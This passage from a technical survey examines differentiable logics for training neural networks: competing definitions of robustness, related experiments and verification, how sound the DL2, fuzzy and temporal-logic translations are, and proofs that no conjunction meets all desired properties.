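Casadio and colleagues wrote classification robustness with "arg max", the operation that picks the highest-scoring class, and concluded that DL2 cannot train for it because arg max is not differentiable. The version in the table, which Flinkow and colleagues use in their paper on quantitative linear logic, expresses the same property as a list of comparisons, so DL2 can train for it. The running example uses this property too. The third of the scores (2.0, 1.5, 1.0) should be the largest, and the DL2 loss is 1.5.

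### Which definitions imply which

In the table below, the outputs are probabilities. The counterexamples use ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1, L = 1 and η = 0.52 unless stated otherwise.

| Implication | Holds? | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz → standard, with δ = εL | Yes | The input moves by at most ε, so the output moves by at most εL |
| Standard → Lipschitz | No | An input change of 0.01 moves an output by 0.05, but L = 1 allows only 0.01 |
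| Strong classification → classification | Only if η > 0.5 | With η = 0.4, the true class has 0.42 and another has 0.45 |
| Classification → strong classification | No | The true class leads with 0.40 against 0.30 and 0.30 |
| Standard or Lipschitz → either kind of classification | No | A network that outputs (0.6, 0.4) for every input never moves, but it gets every image of the second class wrong |
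| Either kind of classification → standard or Lipschitz | No | The true class rises from 0.55 to 0.95 |

Standard robustness implies classification robustness when the correct class leads at x̂ by more than 2δ. Each score can move by at most δ, so the lead shrinks by at most 2δ. If the scores are (1.0, 1.5, 2.0) and the third class is correct, the lead is 0.5. With δ = 0.2, the third score stays at 1.8 or above and the second at 1.7 or below, so the third class still has the highest score.

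Casadio and colleagues call strong classification robustness the stronger of the two classification properties, while Flinkow and colleagues call it the weaker. The first claim assumes probabilities and a threshold above one half. The second is about raw scores, where a threshold on one score doesn't limit the others. On raw scores, neither property implies the other. In the running example, the third score of 1.0 is above a threshold of 0.7 even though it is the lowest. With scores of (0.1, 0.3, 0.5), the third class has the highest score, but that score is below the same threshold.

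The definitions differ most on ambiguous images. Casadio and colleagues imagine a badly written digit that a network rates 51% likely to be a 7. If a tiny perturbation lowers this to 49%, the label flips to 9 and classification robustness fails, even though the output has hardly changed. A perturbation that raises it to 91% leaves the label unchanged and violates only standard robustness. They argue that standard robustness is right in both cases. Their argument is persuasive if someone uses the probabilities, but less so if the next component in the system receives only the label.

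They also object that classification robustness can contradict itself. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the data contain 0.40 with the label 7 and 0.55 with the label 9. With ε = 0.1, the regions around them run from 0.30 to 0.50 and from 0.45 to 0.65, so the specification requires both labels between 0.45 and 0.50. (A tie would satisfy the comparisons in the table, but not a requirement that one label have the strictly highest score.) Standard robustness avoids this conflict because a constant network always satisfies it.

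### Training methods and their targets

Data augmentation, the simplest method, adds perturbed copies of the training images and keeps their labels. It targets classification robustness, but the network trains only on the copies that are sampled. The Vehicle tutorial also notes that a copy may cross the true boundary between two classes, and then the network learns from a wrong label.

Lipschitz regularisation limits the weights directly. One version adjusts each layer's weight matrix after an update so that the layer cannot stretch distances by more than a set factor. Since a ReLU never stretches distances, multiplying the layers' factors gives a valid Lipschitz constant L for the whole network. This bound holds for all inputs and needs no search, but it is often much larger than the smallest valid L.

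Adversarial training looks for the perturbed image with the highest prediction loss and trains on it. With cross-entropy loss, this matches strong classification robustness more closely than standard robustness, the definition Casadio and colleagues pair it with. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Keeping it at or below c throughout the cube means keeping p at or above e^(−c), so a limit of 0.654 corresponds to η = 0.52. Standard robustness also follows if the loss is low enough. For example, if p stays above 0.95 everywhere in the cube, no label's probability can change by more than 0.05.

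A logical loss can target any of the four definitions.

### How adversarial and property-driven training differ

Both methods usually rely on the same PGD search. Their objectives for one training example are:

- adversarial training: max over x of the prediction loss at x
- property-driven training: prediction loss at x̂ + λ × max over x of the logical loss at x

The input with the highest prediction loss may not be the one that most violates the specification. For the ambiguous 7 again, with δ = 0.1, suppose the cube contains one input where the network gives class 7 a probability of 49% and another where it gives 91%. Adversarial training picks the first input, because cross-entropy is 0.71 there and 0.09 at the second. Property-driven training picks the second, because the loss for standard robustness is 0 at the first and 0.30 at the second.

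Property-driven training also keeps the prediction loss on the original image, while basic adversarial training replaces it with the loss on the perturbed image. Changing λ in property-driven training therefore trades accuracy against robustness.

For strong classification robustness on probabilities, cross-entropy (−log p) and the DL2 loss (max(η − p, 0)) have the same worst-case input whenever the property fails, because both grow as p falls below η. Their training updates still differ because their slopes in p differ. At p = 0.1, the slope has size 10 for cross-entropy and 1 for the DL2 loss. At p = 0.6, above the threshold η = 0.52, cross-entropy still pushes p upward, but the DL2 loss is zero and does not.

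For classification robustness, one choice of logic makes the logical loss identical to cross-entropy. Flinkow and colleagues' logic combines comparisons with log-sum-exp, the smooth maximum from the section on signal temporal logic. In the running example, the other scores exceed the third by 1.0 and 0.5, and the third exceeds itself by 0. With the smoothing parameter at 1, the loss is

ln(e^1.0 + e^0.5 + e^0) = 1.68.

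The network's probability for the third class is 0.186, and −ln 0.186 is also 1.68. The two formulas are equal for any scores if the list of comparisons includes the trivial one. Adversarial training is then property-driven training without the prediction loss on the original image.

DL2's sum of shortfalls behaves similarly but can rank inputs differently from cross-entropy. For example, an input with shortfalls of 1.0 and 1.0 has a higher DL2 loss than one with shortfalls of 1.7 and 0 (2.0 versus 1.7) but a lower cross-entropy (1.86 versus 2.01).

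The methods differ even more when a specification allows some mistakes. If it only forbids confusing clothing with footwear, adversarial training may train the network on perturbations that make it mistake a shirt for a coat, which the specification allows.

### Training for one definition and measuring another

Casadio and colleagues tested these relations on Fashion-MNIST and on a reduced set of German traffic signs with 12,660 training images in 10 classes. They trained networks with DL2 losses for strong classification, standard and Lipschitz robustness, using ε = 0.1, η = 0.52, δ = 10 and L = 10. The DL2 loss had a weight of 0.2 and cross-entropy had a weight of 1. The verifier Marabou then checked classification, standard and Lipschitz robustness on 200 test images per dataset. No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image. For classification and standard robustness, each table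 cell gives the percentage of images that satisfied the property, first for Fashion-MNIST and then for the traffic signs.

| Property checked | Data only | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34.0 / 4.5 |
| Standard | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 97.0 |

The Lipschitz-trained networks satisfied standard robustness more often than the networks trained for it. Casadio and colleagues conclude that engineers should train for a stronger property than the one they want to verify. However, the Lipschitz constraint was also stricter, because with L = 10 and ε = 0.1 it let the output move by at most 1, while standard robustness allowed 10. Training for standard robustness with δ = 1 might have done as well, but the experiment did not test this.

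The same difference could explain why every network failed on Lipschitz robustness. If a network is roughly linear within the cube, its output changes most at the edge. Standard robustness then allows a slope of up to 100 and Lipschitz robustness a slope of up to 10, so a network with a slope of 50 would pass the first test and fail the second. The verifier may also have contributed to the failures, since Casadio and colleagues describe Lipschitz robustness as not yet feasible for tools such as Marabou.

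Training for strong classification robustness improved classification robustness by only one image in 200 on each dataset, even though the strong property is supposed to imply the weaker one. That implication requires the outputs to be probabilities, but these networks produced raw scores between −100 and 100 because Marabou could not handle softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. If the threshold of 0.52 applied to the raw scores, as the description suggests, it was very easy to meet. The Lipschitz-trained network's 34% on clothing is easier to understand, because a class with a large lead keeps it when the scores change only slightly.

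The search for violations may also have favoured some definitions. The paper defines PGD in terms of the prediction loss and gives no separate version for the other constraints. If training used that version, the search would have tended to miss violations in which the network suddenly becomes more confident in the correct label.

Casadio and colleagues also attacked networks trained in other ways. Adversarial training gave the best protection against violations of standard and strong classification robustness, with Lipschitz training next. It also lowered accuracy the most, from 88.2% to 85.1% on clothing and from 92.4% to 83.5% on signs. The Lipschitz-trained networks reached 86.6% and 93.1%. Data augmentation made small networks easier to attack than training on the original data alone, though it helped somewhat on an 18-layer network. This comparison doesn't settle whether cross-entropy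 is a better loss for robustness than the logical losses, because adversarial training put all its weight on perturbed images and the logical losses had a weight of only 0.2. The team also did not run the verifier on the adversarially trained networks.

A definition's parameters can matter as much as the definition itself. The Vehicle tutorial tries to verify a small Fashion-MNIST network on 500 images at four values of ε. The network passed on 82.6% of the images at the smallest value and on none at the largest.

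Later work by overlapping teams supports part of these findings. In *General Framework*, Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST networks for standard robustness with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. With DL2, constraint security rose from 0.49% to 92.38%, while prediction accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. With fuzzy logic, security rose to 92.18% and accuracy fell to 86.27%. This confirms that a logical loss can make violations of the property it targets much harder to find. However, the team did not test whether the benefit carries over to other definitions of robustness, and they used attacks instead of a verifier. The 2026 experiments on quantitative linear logic include verified rates for both classification properties, but each network is again checked only on the property it was trained for.

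### Regions for sentences

All four definitions assume that the cube contains inputs that matter. This is reasonable for images, since every point in the cube (once clipped to valid pixel values) is an image. A language classifier, however, receives an embedding, a list of numbers that another network computes from a sentence. Most points in the embedding space correspond to no sentence, and nobody can invert the embedding to see which sentences a region contains.

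Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied this problem on two tasks: recognising questions such as "Are you a robot?", which a chatbot may be legally required to answer truthfully, and recognising medical queries. They found that shrinking the cubes made them easier to verify but left few unseen sentences inside them. A network could therefore get a perfect verification score on cubes that contained no sentence anyone would type.

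They instead build each region from variations of a sentence. They introduce typos, repeat or reorder words, or have a language model rephrase the sentence, then embed all the versions and draw the smallest hyper-rectangle that contains them. For example, "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six word-level variations become seven points inside one hyper-rectangle.

For example, suppose a question has the two-dimensional embedding (0, 0) and a rephrasing has (0.4, 0.02). A cube around the question, here a square, needs ε = 0.4 to include the rephrasing, so its area is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The smallest box around both points has an area of 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, which is 80 times smaller. If the points lie along a diagonal, even the smallest box includes a lot of empty space, so the team first rotates the data to line up with the axes. The convex hull, the tightest convex shape around the points,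 would be more precise, but computing it takes too long in many dimensions.

As in ordinary adversarial training, the network learns to classify the worst points PGD finds correctly, except that PGD now searches inside each box with a separate step size for every dimension, because a box can be wide in one and narrow in another. Casadio and colleagues report that these boxes were easier to verify than cubes and more likely to contain unseen rephrasings, because of both their size and their shape. Training inside the boxes also generally produced more verifiable networks than data augmentation or PGD inside cubes.

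How good the boxes are depends on the sentences and embeddings used to build them. When the language model Vicuna was asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of this rephrasing falls inside the box, a proof that the whole box gets the same label guarantees that the network misclassifies the rephrasing.

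## What it means for a translation to be sound

Papers on differentiable logics use "sound" for several different guarantees. Even the strongest covers only one of the steps between a low training loss and a network that meets its specification.

### Four guarantees

Soundness leads from the number to the truth: if the loss or truth value reaches a stated value, the formula is true. Completeness leads the other way, from a true formula to that value. Researchers make four claims of this kind:

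- In DL2, the loss is 0 if and only if the formula is true.
- In temporal logics, a positive value means true and a negative value means false.
- In fuzzy logics, the truth value should be 1 if and only if the formula is true.
- In any logic, a lower loss should mean that the formula is closer to true.

The running example, with scores of (2.0, 1.5, 1.0), can test the first three. Let A be "the third score is at least the first" and B be "the third score is at least the second", both of which are false. The fuzzy rows use the relative formula for comparisons and 1 − a for negation.

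| Logic | Counts as true | "A or B" (false) | "not A" (true) | "if not A, then B" (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | loss of 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Temporal logic, exact rules | above 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Gödel, S-implication | 1 | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.8 |
| Gödel, R-implication | 1 | 0.8 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Product, S-implication | 1 | 0.933 | 0.333 | 0.933 |
| Product, R-implication | 1 | 0.933 | 0.333 | 1 |
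| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 1 |

DL2 and temporal logic evaluate all three formulas correctly. Łukasiewicz logic accepts both false ones, so it is unsound. The R-implications accept the last formula because they return 1 whenever the premise's value is no higher than the conclusion's, and here a true premise has a value of only 0.333. Ślusarz and colleagues say this behaviour is why they could not prove Łukasiewicz logic sound. Their proofs for Gödel and product logic use the S-implications.

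Every fuzzy logic in the table is incomplete, since each gives the true statement "not A" a value of 0.333. The loss would therefore still be 0.667, and training would keep pushing the third score down. The traditional negation of Gödel and product logic, which returns 0 unless its input is exactly 0, is worse because it gives "not A" the value 0 and therefore "not not A" the value 1, although A is false.

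Soundness also depends on the rule for comparisons. When Affeldt and colleagues formalised these logics in a proof assistant, they found errors in how earlier work had scaled fuzzy comparisons to the range from 0 to 1. Their corrected rule divides by x + y and, as printed, returns 1 whenever x = −y, presumably to avoid dividing by zero. This makes "5 ≤ −5" completely true. Flinkow and colleagues' version avoids the problem by dividing by |x| + |y| instead.

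For temporal logics, the difficulty arises when a formula's value is exactly 0. The true comparison "3 ≤ 3" and its false negation both have the value 0, so one of them is misclassified whether 0 counts as true or false. The problem is worst for equalities, because "x = y" has the value −|x − y|, which is never positive.

The graded claim requires a measure of "closer to true". One candidate is the smallest amount by which the margins of the comparisons must shift to make the formula true. The exact temporal rules compute this amount if each comparison appears only once in the formula. For "A or B", the amount is 0.5.

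DL2's loss only bounds the size of a violation. If a conjunction has loss c, none of its comparisons is off by more than c. If a disjunction of n comparisons has loss c, the one closest to holding is off by at most the nth root of c. With ten comparisons, all of them can be off by 0.1 when the loss is only 10⁻¹⁰. DL2 can also rank networks wrongly. A network that misses A and B by 0.5 each has a loss of 0.25 on "A or B", while one that misses them by 0.2 and 2 has a loss of 0.4, although it needs a smaller correction. The exact temporal rules avoid this mistake, but they pass gradient to only one comparison.

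### One language for several logics

Such comparisons are easier when all the logics share a syntax. Originally they did not, and none could express "for all images in this region" in its own language. In 2023, Ślusarz and colleagues proposed the Logic of Differentiable Logics (LDL), a typed language with both vectors and quantifiers.

LDL has types for truth values, real numbers, vectors of a given length, positions in a vector, and functions. For example, a classifier that assigns 10 scores to an image of 28 by 28 pixels is a function from vectors of length 784 to vectors of length 10. The type of a position includes the vector's length, so a specification that refers to an eleventh score fails type checking before training starts.

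Arithmetic, vector lookups and function calls mean the same thing under every logic. Only the range of truth values, the comparisons and the connectives change, so a user can switch from DL2 to product logic without changing the specification. Ślusarz and colleagues reverse the sign of DL2's loss so that a higher value means "more true" in every logic.

LDL treats "for all" over a finite set, such as the 784 pixels, as a conjunction with one part per element. Over an infinite set, such as all images in a region, "for all" is meant to give the truth value at the worst input. The formal definition takes an expected value over a small ball around that input and lets the ball shrink to a point. As printed, it omits the division by the ball's probability, so for an ordinary continuous distribution the result tends to 0 for any formula. In DL2, where 0 means true, every such statement would then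 hold. The soundness proofs assume the intended meaning.

The logics also differ in whether distributing a quantifier over "and" can change the loss. "For all x, A and B" is equivalent to "for all x, A, and for all x, B", but DL2 can give them different losses. Suppose A fails by 1 at one input, B fails by 1 at another, and both hold everywhere else. The first statement then has a loss of 1, which is the loss at its worst input, while the second has a loss of 2, because DL2 adds the losses of its two parts. Among the logics that Ślusarz and colleagues compare, only Gödel's gives equal values in all such cases. This does not affect DL2's soundness, because one loss is 0 exactly when the other is.

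Quantifiers over real numbers also complicate the definition of soundness, because no general procedure can decide which formulas are true. Ślusarz and colleagues therefore compare each logic with LJ, a standard system of proof rules. They call a logic sound if every formula with the top truth value is provable in LJ, and complete if every provable formula has the top value. They find that DL2, Gödel and product logic are sound by this definition, but that Łukasiewicz, Yager and the Varnai–Dimarogonas logic, which they call STL, are not.

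The verdict on STL depends partly on the definition of soundness, which requires a single top value. Ślusarz and colleagues tried using infinity as that value, but "3 ≤ 5" has the value 2, and no comparison of ordinary numbers reaches infinity, so soundness would hold only vacuously. In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues proved a more useful version of soundness for a fragment of the logic, though they still wanted a better approach to negation.

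Logicians also use "sound" in another sense, calling a set of proof rules sound if everything it proves is true in the logic. The 2026 formalisation by Affeldt and colleagues lists a calculus for Łukasiewicz logic that is sound in this sense, which is compatible with the earlier finding that the logic itself is unsound.

### From a low loss to a true specification

Suppose training ends with an average logical loss of 0.001. Concluding that the specification holds takes five premises, and each can fail.

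The translation must be sound at a single input. Łukasiewicz logic already fails here, as its value for "A or B" showed.

The search must find the worst input in the region. For the earlier network f(x) = 1.1 − 2|x − 0.8| and the property f(x) ≤ 1, checking ten evenly spaced inputs from 0.05 to 0.95 finds no violation, because the highest values are exactly 1, at 0.75 and 0.85. The peak of 1.1 lies between them. Such checks can prove a property if the slope has a known limit. Here the slope never exceeds 2 and every input is within 0.05 of a checked point, so f can be at most 0.1 above the highest value found. The property would follow if that value were 0.9 or less. But the same grid for an image with 784 pixels would need 10⁷⁸⁴ points. PGD checks far fewer and gives no such bound. In their experiments, Ślusarz and colleagues sampled inputs at random instead of searching for the worst one.

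A low average must also imply something about each training point and about inputs outside the training data. An average DL2 loss of 0.001 over 1,000 points could mean that one point has a loss of 1 and the rest have 0, so the specification holds at 99.9% of them, or that every point has a loss of 0.001, so it holds at none. Signed losses are harder to interpret because large margins at some points can cancel violations at others. Nine points with a loss of −1 and one with a loss of 5 have an average of −0.4, which is negative even though one point violates the specification.

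An average over the training points does not show whether a property holds elsewhere, because training fitted the weights to those points. New data support a statistical claim. If a search finds no violation around any of 1,000 new images, then with 95% confidence it would find violations around fewer than 0.3% of images from the same source. This does not rule out violations that the search misses, and it does not apply to images of a different kind. A global property such as φ₂ is simpler in this respect because its region is the same for every training example.

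The formula used in training must express the specification the network is meant to satisfy. Daggitt and colleagues note that teams usually write a specification separately for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and judge informally that the versions agree. Their example is a car controller that reads the car's current and previous distance from the centre of the road, in metres. Whenever both readings put the car within 3.25 metres of the centre, the output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. But the network receives the readings rescaled from [−4, 4] to [0, 1].

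If the current reading is 2 and the previous one is 1, the output must be between −4.25 and −1.75. If the training code applies the same formula to the rescaled readings, 0.75 and 0.625, it accepts any output between −2.125 and 0.375. A controller that outputs 0 would then have no logical loss at this input but still violate the real property. Mistakes in translating by hand have the same effect. In a worked example for LDL, Ślusarz and colleagues print the DL2 loss of "d ≤ v" as max(v − d, 0) instead of max(d − v, 0), which penalises only differences smaller than v, the ones the constraint allows.

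Finally, reasoning about real numbers must carry over to the rounded numbers that computers use. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Adding 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. If a network computes a score this way and the specification requires a score of at least 0.5, the order of the additions determines whether the network meets the specification. That order can differ between the computer that trains the network and the device that runs it.

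### Whether the loss has to give the guarantee

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that a guarantee like DL2's is of little use because the loss never reaches exactly 0 in practice. They add that the guarantee does not explain why reducing the loss should bring a network closer to its specification. They also object to its yes-or-no notion of truth, under which one network can satisfy a specification while a nearly identical one does not.

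The first objection is too strong for single inputs. When the scores are (1.0, 1.5, 2.0), the DL2 loss for "the third is the largest" is exactly 0, and it stays 0 under small changes to the scores. The objection is more convincing for equalities, which rounding can break, and for averages over large datasets, where one violation makes the loss positive.

The second objection is harder to answer. DL2's theorem gives no reason to prefer a loss of 1.2 to one of 1.5. Capucci and colleagues prove that every value of their loss has a logical meaning, as a degree of provability. But their theorem concerns a formula at one input, and they acknowledge that their theory does not yet cover "for all" over a continuous region. Of the five premises, their theorem strengthens only the one about translation.

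One reply to the whole criticism is that a verifier can provide the guarantee. In Daggitt and colleagues' method, training only has to produce a network for which a verifier can prove the property. The proof does not depend on the logical loss, the PGD search or an average over data, but it does require the right formula and safe handling of rounding. For a local property, it covers only the regions submitted to the verifier.

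If a team verifies the network after training, an unsound loss mainly makes training less effective. Training may stop correcting a violation because its loss is already 0, but the verifier can still detect the violation. Without verification, an unsound loss is more serious, because a training loss of 0 may be the only evidence anyone checks. An incomplete loss keeps changing a network that already satisfies the specification, which may reduce its accuracy.

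## Why no conjunction has every desired property

Many different conjunctions are sound, so soundness alone does not determine how a logic should combine the parts of an "and". Three further requirements seem reasonable, but no function meets all three, so each existing logic fails to meet at least one.

Let A(x, y) be the value of a conjunction whose parts have the values x and y. Higher means more true throughout this section, so DL2's losses get a minus sign and its conjunction adds numbers that are zero or negative. The requirements are:

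- Idempotence: A(x, x) = x. Repeating a requirement changes nothing, so an accidental duplicate cannot pull training toward one part of the specification.
- Associativity: A(x, A(y, z)) = A(A(x, y), z). Grouping doesn't matter, so brackets have no effect on the loss and software can build a long conjunction out of pairs.
- Shadow-lifting, in its strict form: A(x, y) rises whenever x or y rises. Progress on any violated part then shows up in the whole.

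### The proof

Suppose A meets all three requirements, and take any two different values x and y. Associativity and then idempotence give

A(x, A(x, y)) = A(A(x, x), y) = A(x, y).

With x as the first part, the second parts A(x, y) and y therefore lead to the same result. A strictly increasing function never gives the same result for two different inputs, so A(x, y) = y. The mirror argument starts from

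A(A(x, y), y) = A(x, A(y, y)) = A(x, y)

and gives A(x, y) = x. Both can hold only if x = y, which contradicts the choice of two different values.

In the running example, the scores are (2.0, 1.5, 1.0) and the third should be the largest. The two comparisons have robustness −1.0 and −0.5, and their conjunction would have to equal both numbers, which is impossible. The proof needs no calculus and works on any scale with at least two values, so restricting the logic to violated formulas or to the interval from 0 to 1 does not avoid the contradiction.

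Varnai and Dimarogonas first remarked on this conflict, but they described it as one between shadow-lifting and associativity alone. Their example compares the values {1, 1, 1+ε} with {1, 1+ε, 1+ε}. Merging the repeated entries turns both into {1, 1+ε}, although the second set should score higher. Merging repeated entries requires idempotence, so the example relies on all three properties. Without idempotence there is no conflict. DL2's addition, for example, is associative and also shadow-lifting, because it has a slope of 1 in each conjunct. Affeldt and colleagues name all three properties in their 2024 paper, but they call the result proven in one place and conjectured in another.

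### The local definition

Varnai and Dimarogonas formally define shadow-lifting as a weaker property than strict increase. Their definition requires the conjunction to have a positive slope in each part only at points where all the parts have the same nonzero value, so their own conjunction can satisfy it without increasing every time a part does.

Weakening the definition doesn't remove the conflict if A is differentiable at those points. Fix x and let g(y) = A(x, y). By the first step of the proof, g(g(y)) = g(y). Let s be the slope of g at y = x. Since g(x) = x, the chain rule gives s² = s, so s must be 1 if it is positive. The same holds for the slope in the other part, so two positive slopes add up to 2. But by idempotence, raising both parts by a small amount h raises the conjunction by h, so the slopes must add up to 1.

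### The price of a meaningful sign

In temporal logics, the sign of the value must also show whether the formula holds, and this creates a second conflict. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no conjunction can have a correct sign, be idempotent and be smooth everywhere.

Suppose the first part of a conjunction A(x, y) is 0 and the second is positive. A must turn negative as soon as x does, so by continuity A(0, y) = 0. Since this holds for every positive y, the slope of A at (0, 0) is 0 in y and, by the same argument, in x. If A were smooth there, raising both x and y to a small h would leave it at roughly 0, but idempotence requires it to rise to h.

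The flat stretch also rules out strict shadow-lifting, even without assuming associativity or idempotence, because improving one part there cannot raise the whole while the other part stays at 0. This does not apply to DL2, because its values cannot exceed 0 and so neither part can improve beyond that point.

Varnai and Dimarogonas required only a weaker form of smoothness, which allows kinks where several parts tie for the smallest value. They also required that the conjunction lie between its smallest and largest parts, and that multiplying all the parts by a positive number multiply the conjunction by the same number. These requirements are why their conjunction is not monotone.

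Suppose one part is −1 and the other is very large and positive. Dividing both by a large number puts the first just below 0 and the second at an ordinary positive value, and divides the conjunction by the same number. The conjunction can never be below its smallest part, so its slope in that part is at most 1 just below 0 and at least 1 just above. Smoothness makes the two agree, so the slope at 0 is exactly 1, and close to 0 the conjunction almost equals its smallest part. Scaling back up shows that the original conjunction must approach −1 as the large part grows. The conjunction also equals −1 when both parts are −1. Shadow-lifting makes it rise from there as one part starts to improve, so it has to fall again as that part keeps growing.

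### What each logic gives up

The last column of this table uses the local definition.

| Conjunction | Idempotent | Associative | Strictly increasing | Positive slopes where all parts are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel, standard STL) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Product | No | Yes | Yes, if no part is 0 | Yes, if no part is 0 |
| Addition (DL2) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz, Yager | No | Yes | No | Not at low values |
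| Varnai–Dimarogonas | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The mean is both idempotent and strictly increasing, but it is a poor conjunction because it can make a violated specification look satisfied. For example, the mean of −1 and 3 is 1. The log-sum-exp minimum, like the product and addition, is not idempotent, since repeating a part lowers the result by ln(2)/k.

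We can see the effect of non-associativity by adding a requirement to the running example that the third score be at least 1.2. The score falls short by 0.2, so the three parts have robustness −1.0, −0.5 and −0.2. The Varnai–Dimarogonas values use ν = 3.

| Conjunction | All three at once | (First and second) and third | First and (second and third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |
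| Addition | −1.700 | −1.700 | −1.700 |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas | −0.895 | −0.884 | −0.930 |
| Arithmetic mean | −0.567 | −0.475 | −0.675 |

The source of these differences is clearest when conjunction is defined as the mean. In A ∧ (B ∧ C), A has a weight of one half, while B and C each have a weight of one quarter. The placement of the brackets therefore determines which requirement matters most in training, even though it makes no difference in classical logic.

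Varnai and Dimarogonas avoid nesting by defining a separate function for each number of parts, so software must flatten "A and B and C" into one list before computing the loss. Equivalent formulas can still have different values, because "always (A and B)" groups the margins by time step, while "always A, and always B" groups them by requirement.

A lack of idempotence is easier to work around, at least partly. Software can delete literal duplicates before translating a formula, but it cannot easily detect that "x ≤ 1" and "2x ≤ 2" are equivalent, or that two long requirements overlap.

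### What proof assistants have checked

Coq, since renamed Rocq, is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of the proofs people write. In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues used it to define DL2, four fuzzy logics and the Varnai–Dimarogonas logic in a shared language, then proved which properties each has. Their results on idempotence and associativity agree with the table of sacrifices above. Proving associativity takes one line for DL2, because addition of real numbers is associative, and about 100 lines for Yager. Coq checked the proofs that some logics have shadow-lifting, but the arguments that others lack it are only on paper.

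The work exposed mistakes that had gone unnoticed on paper, including the faulty scaling of fuzzy comparisons. The team had also tried to prove Yager logic sound by analogy with other fuzzy logics, overlooking that Yager logic with p = 1 is Łukasiewicz logic, which is unsound.

Their completed proof of shadow-lifting for the Varnai–Dimarogonas conjunction evaluates a limit of the form 0/0 with L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces such a ratio with the ratio of the derivatives. Coq's analysis library lacked the rule, so the team had to prove it first. Varnai and Dimarogonas write out the case where the smallest part is negative and say that the positive case follows the same pattern, although the team reports that they covered only the positive case.

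The Coq definition of shadow-lifting also has a gap. As printed, it requires positive slopes only at positive values, and even the lemma about the formula for negative parts assumes a positive value. But violated constraints have negative values in both DL2 and the Varnai–Dimarogonas logic. The property still holds there, because DL2's slope is 1 everywhere and the original hand calculation covers the negative case of the other logic. However, a proof assistant checks only the statement it is given, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the intended one.

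### Two kinds of "and"

Affeldt and colleagues' extended paper, published in February 2026, increases the formal development from 4,281 to 9,372 lines. It places most of these logics in a common algebraic structure, the residuated lattice, which logicians have long used to study fuzzy logics.

A residuated lattice has two conjunctions. One, written ∧, is the minimum in all the logics here. The other, written ⊙, is the operation that gives each logic its character, such as multiplication in product logic or addition in DL2. Both must be associative. The structure also has an implication, ⇒, tied to ⊙ by the rule

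x ⊙ y ≤ z exactly when y ≤ (x ⇒ z).

This is the definition of fuzzy logic's R-implications, extended to any ⊙.

The structure does not get around the impossibility proof, but it makes the choice between properties explicit. In DL2, ∧ is idempotent and ⊙ has shadow-lifting, so the author of a specification could choose between them for each "and". Gödel logic offers no such choice, because both of its conjunctions are the minimum. The Varnai–Dimarogonas logic does not fit the structure, because its conjunction is not associative. Its limit as ν grows, STL∞, does fit, but its conjunction is the minimum, which lacks shadow-lifting.

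DL2 fits only after its implication is changed. The original rewrites "if P then Q" as "not P or Q", which does not obey the rule above, so Affeldt and colleagues replace it with −max(x − z, 0), where x is the value of the premise and z is the value of the conclusion. In the running example, the statement "if the third score is at least the second, it is at least the first" is true because its premise is false, and the original DL2 gives it a loss of 0. In the new version, the premise has the value −0.5 and the conclusion −1.0, so the implication has the value −0.5, a loss of 0.5. Results about the new implication therefore do not apply to networks trained with the old one.

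### Proof rules for DL2 and STL∞

The extended paper also gives proof calculi, which are sets of rules for deriving one statement from others without computing any values. The rules apply to lists of sequents, called hypersequents. A sequent lists assumptions and conclusions, and in DL2 it holds when the sum of the assumptions' values is at most the sum of the conclusions' values. A hypersequent holds if at least one of its sequents does.

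Proving a rule sound for DL2 is mostly arithmetic. For example, if the sequents "Q₁, R₁ prove P" and "Q₂, R₂ prove S" both hold, one rule lets us infer that "Q₁, Q₂ prove P" or "R₁, R₂ prove S" holds. The proof compares the values of Q₂ and R₁. If Q₂ is no larger than R₁, replacing R₁ with Q₂ in the first sequent cannot raise the sum on its left, so "Q₁, Q₂ prove P" holds. If Q₂ is larger, replacing Q₂ with R₁ in the second sequent cannot raise the sum on its left either, so "R₁, R₂ prove S" holds.

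In ordinary logic, a proof can use an assumption any number of times. This is not true in DL2, because its conjunction is not idempotent. If A has the value −0.5, two copies of A prove "A ⊙ A", because both sides equal −1.0. One copy does not, because −0.5 is greater than −1.0. The DL2 calculus therefore has no rule for merging two copies of an assumption, while the calculus for STL∞ does.

| Logic | Sound against ordinary true-or-false logic (2024) | Residuated lattice (2026) | Sound proof calculus (2026) |
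|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yager | No | Yes | Unknown |
| DL2 | Without negation | Yes, with the new implication | Yes, without the original "or" |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas | Without negation | No | None proposed |
| STL∞ | Not studied | Yes | Without negation |

The calculus for DL2 omits the product that the original logic uses for "or", because that product is not a proper dual of addition. It instead defines "or" as the maximum of the two values, which corresponds to the smaller loss. The calculus for STL∞ omits negation because the standard rules for it are unsound there. Affeldt and colleagues show that both calculi can derive every lattice axiom except the rule for implication. This test can reveal missing rules, but passing it does not prove that a calculus can derive everything it should.

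### From proved properties to training

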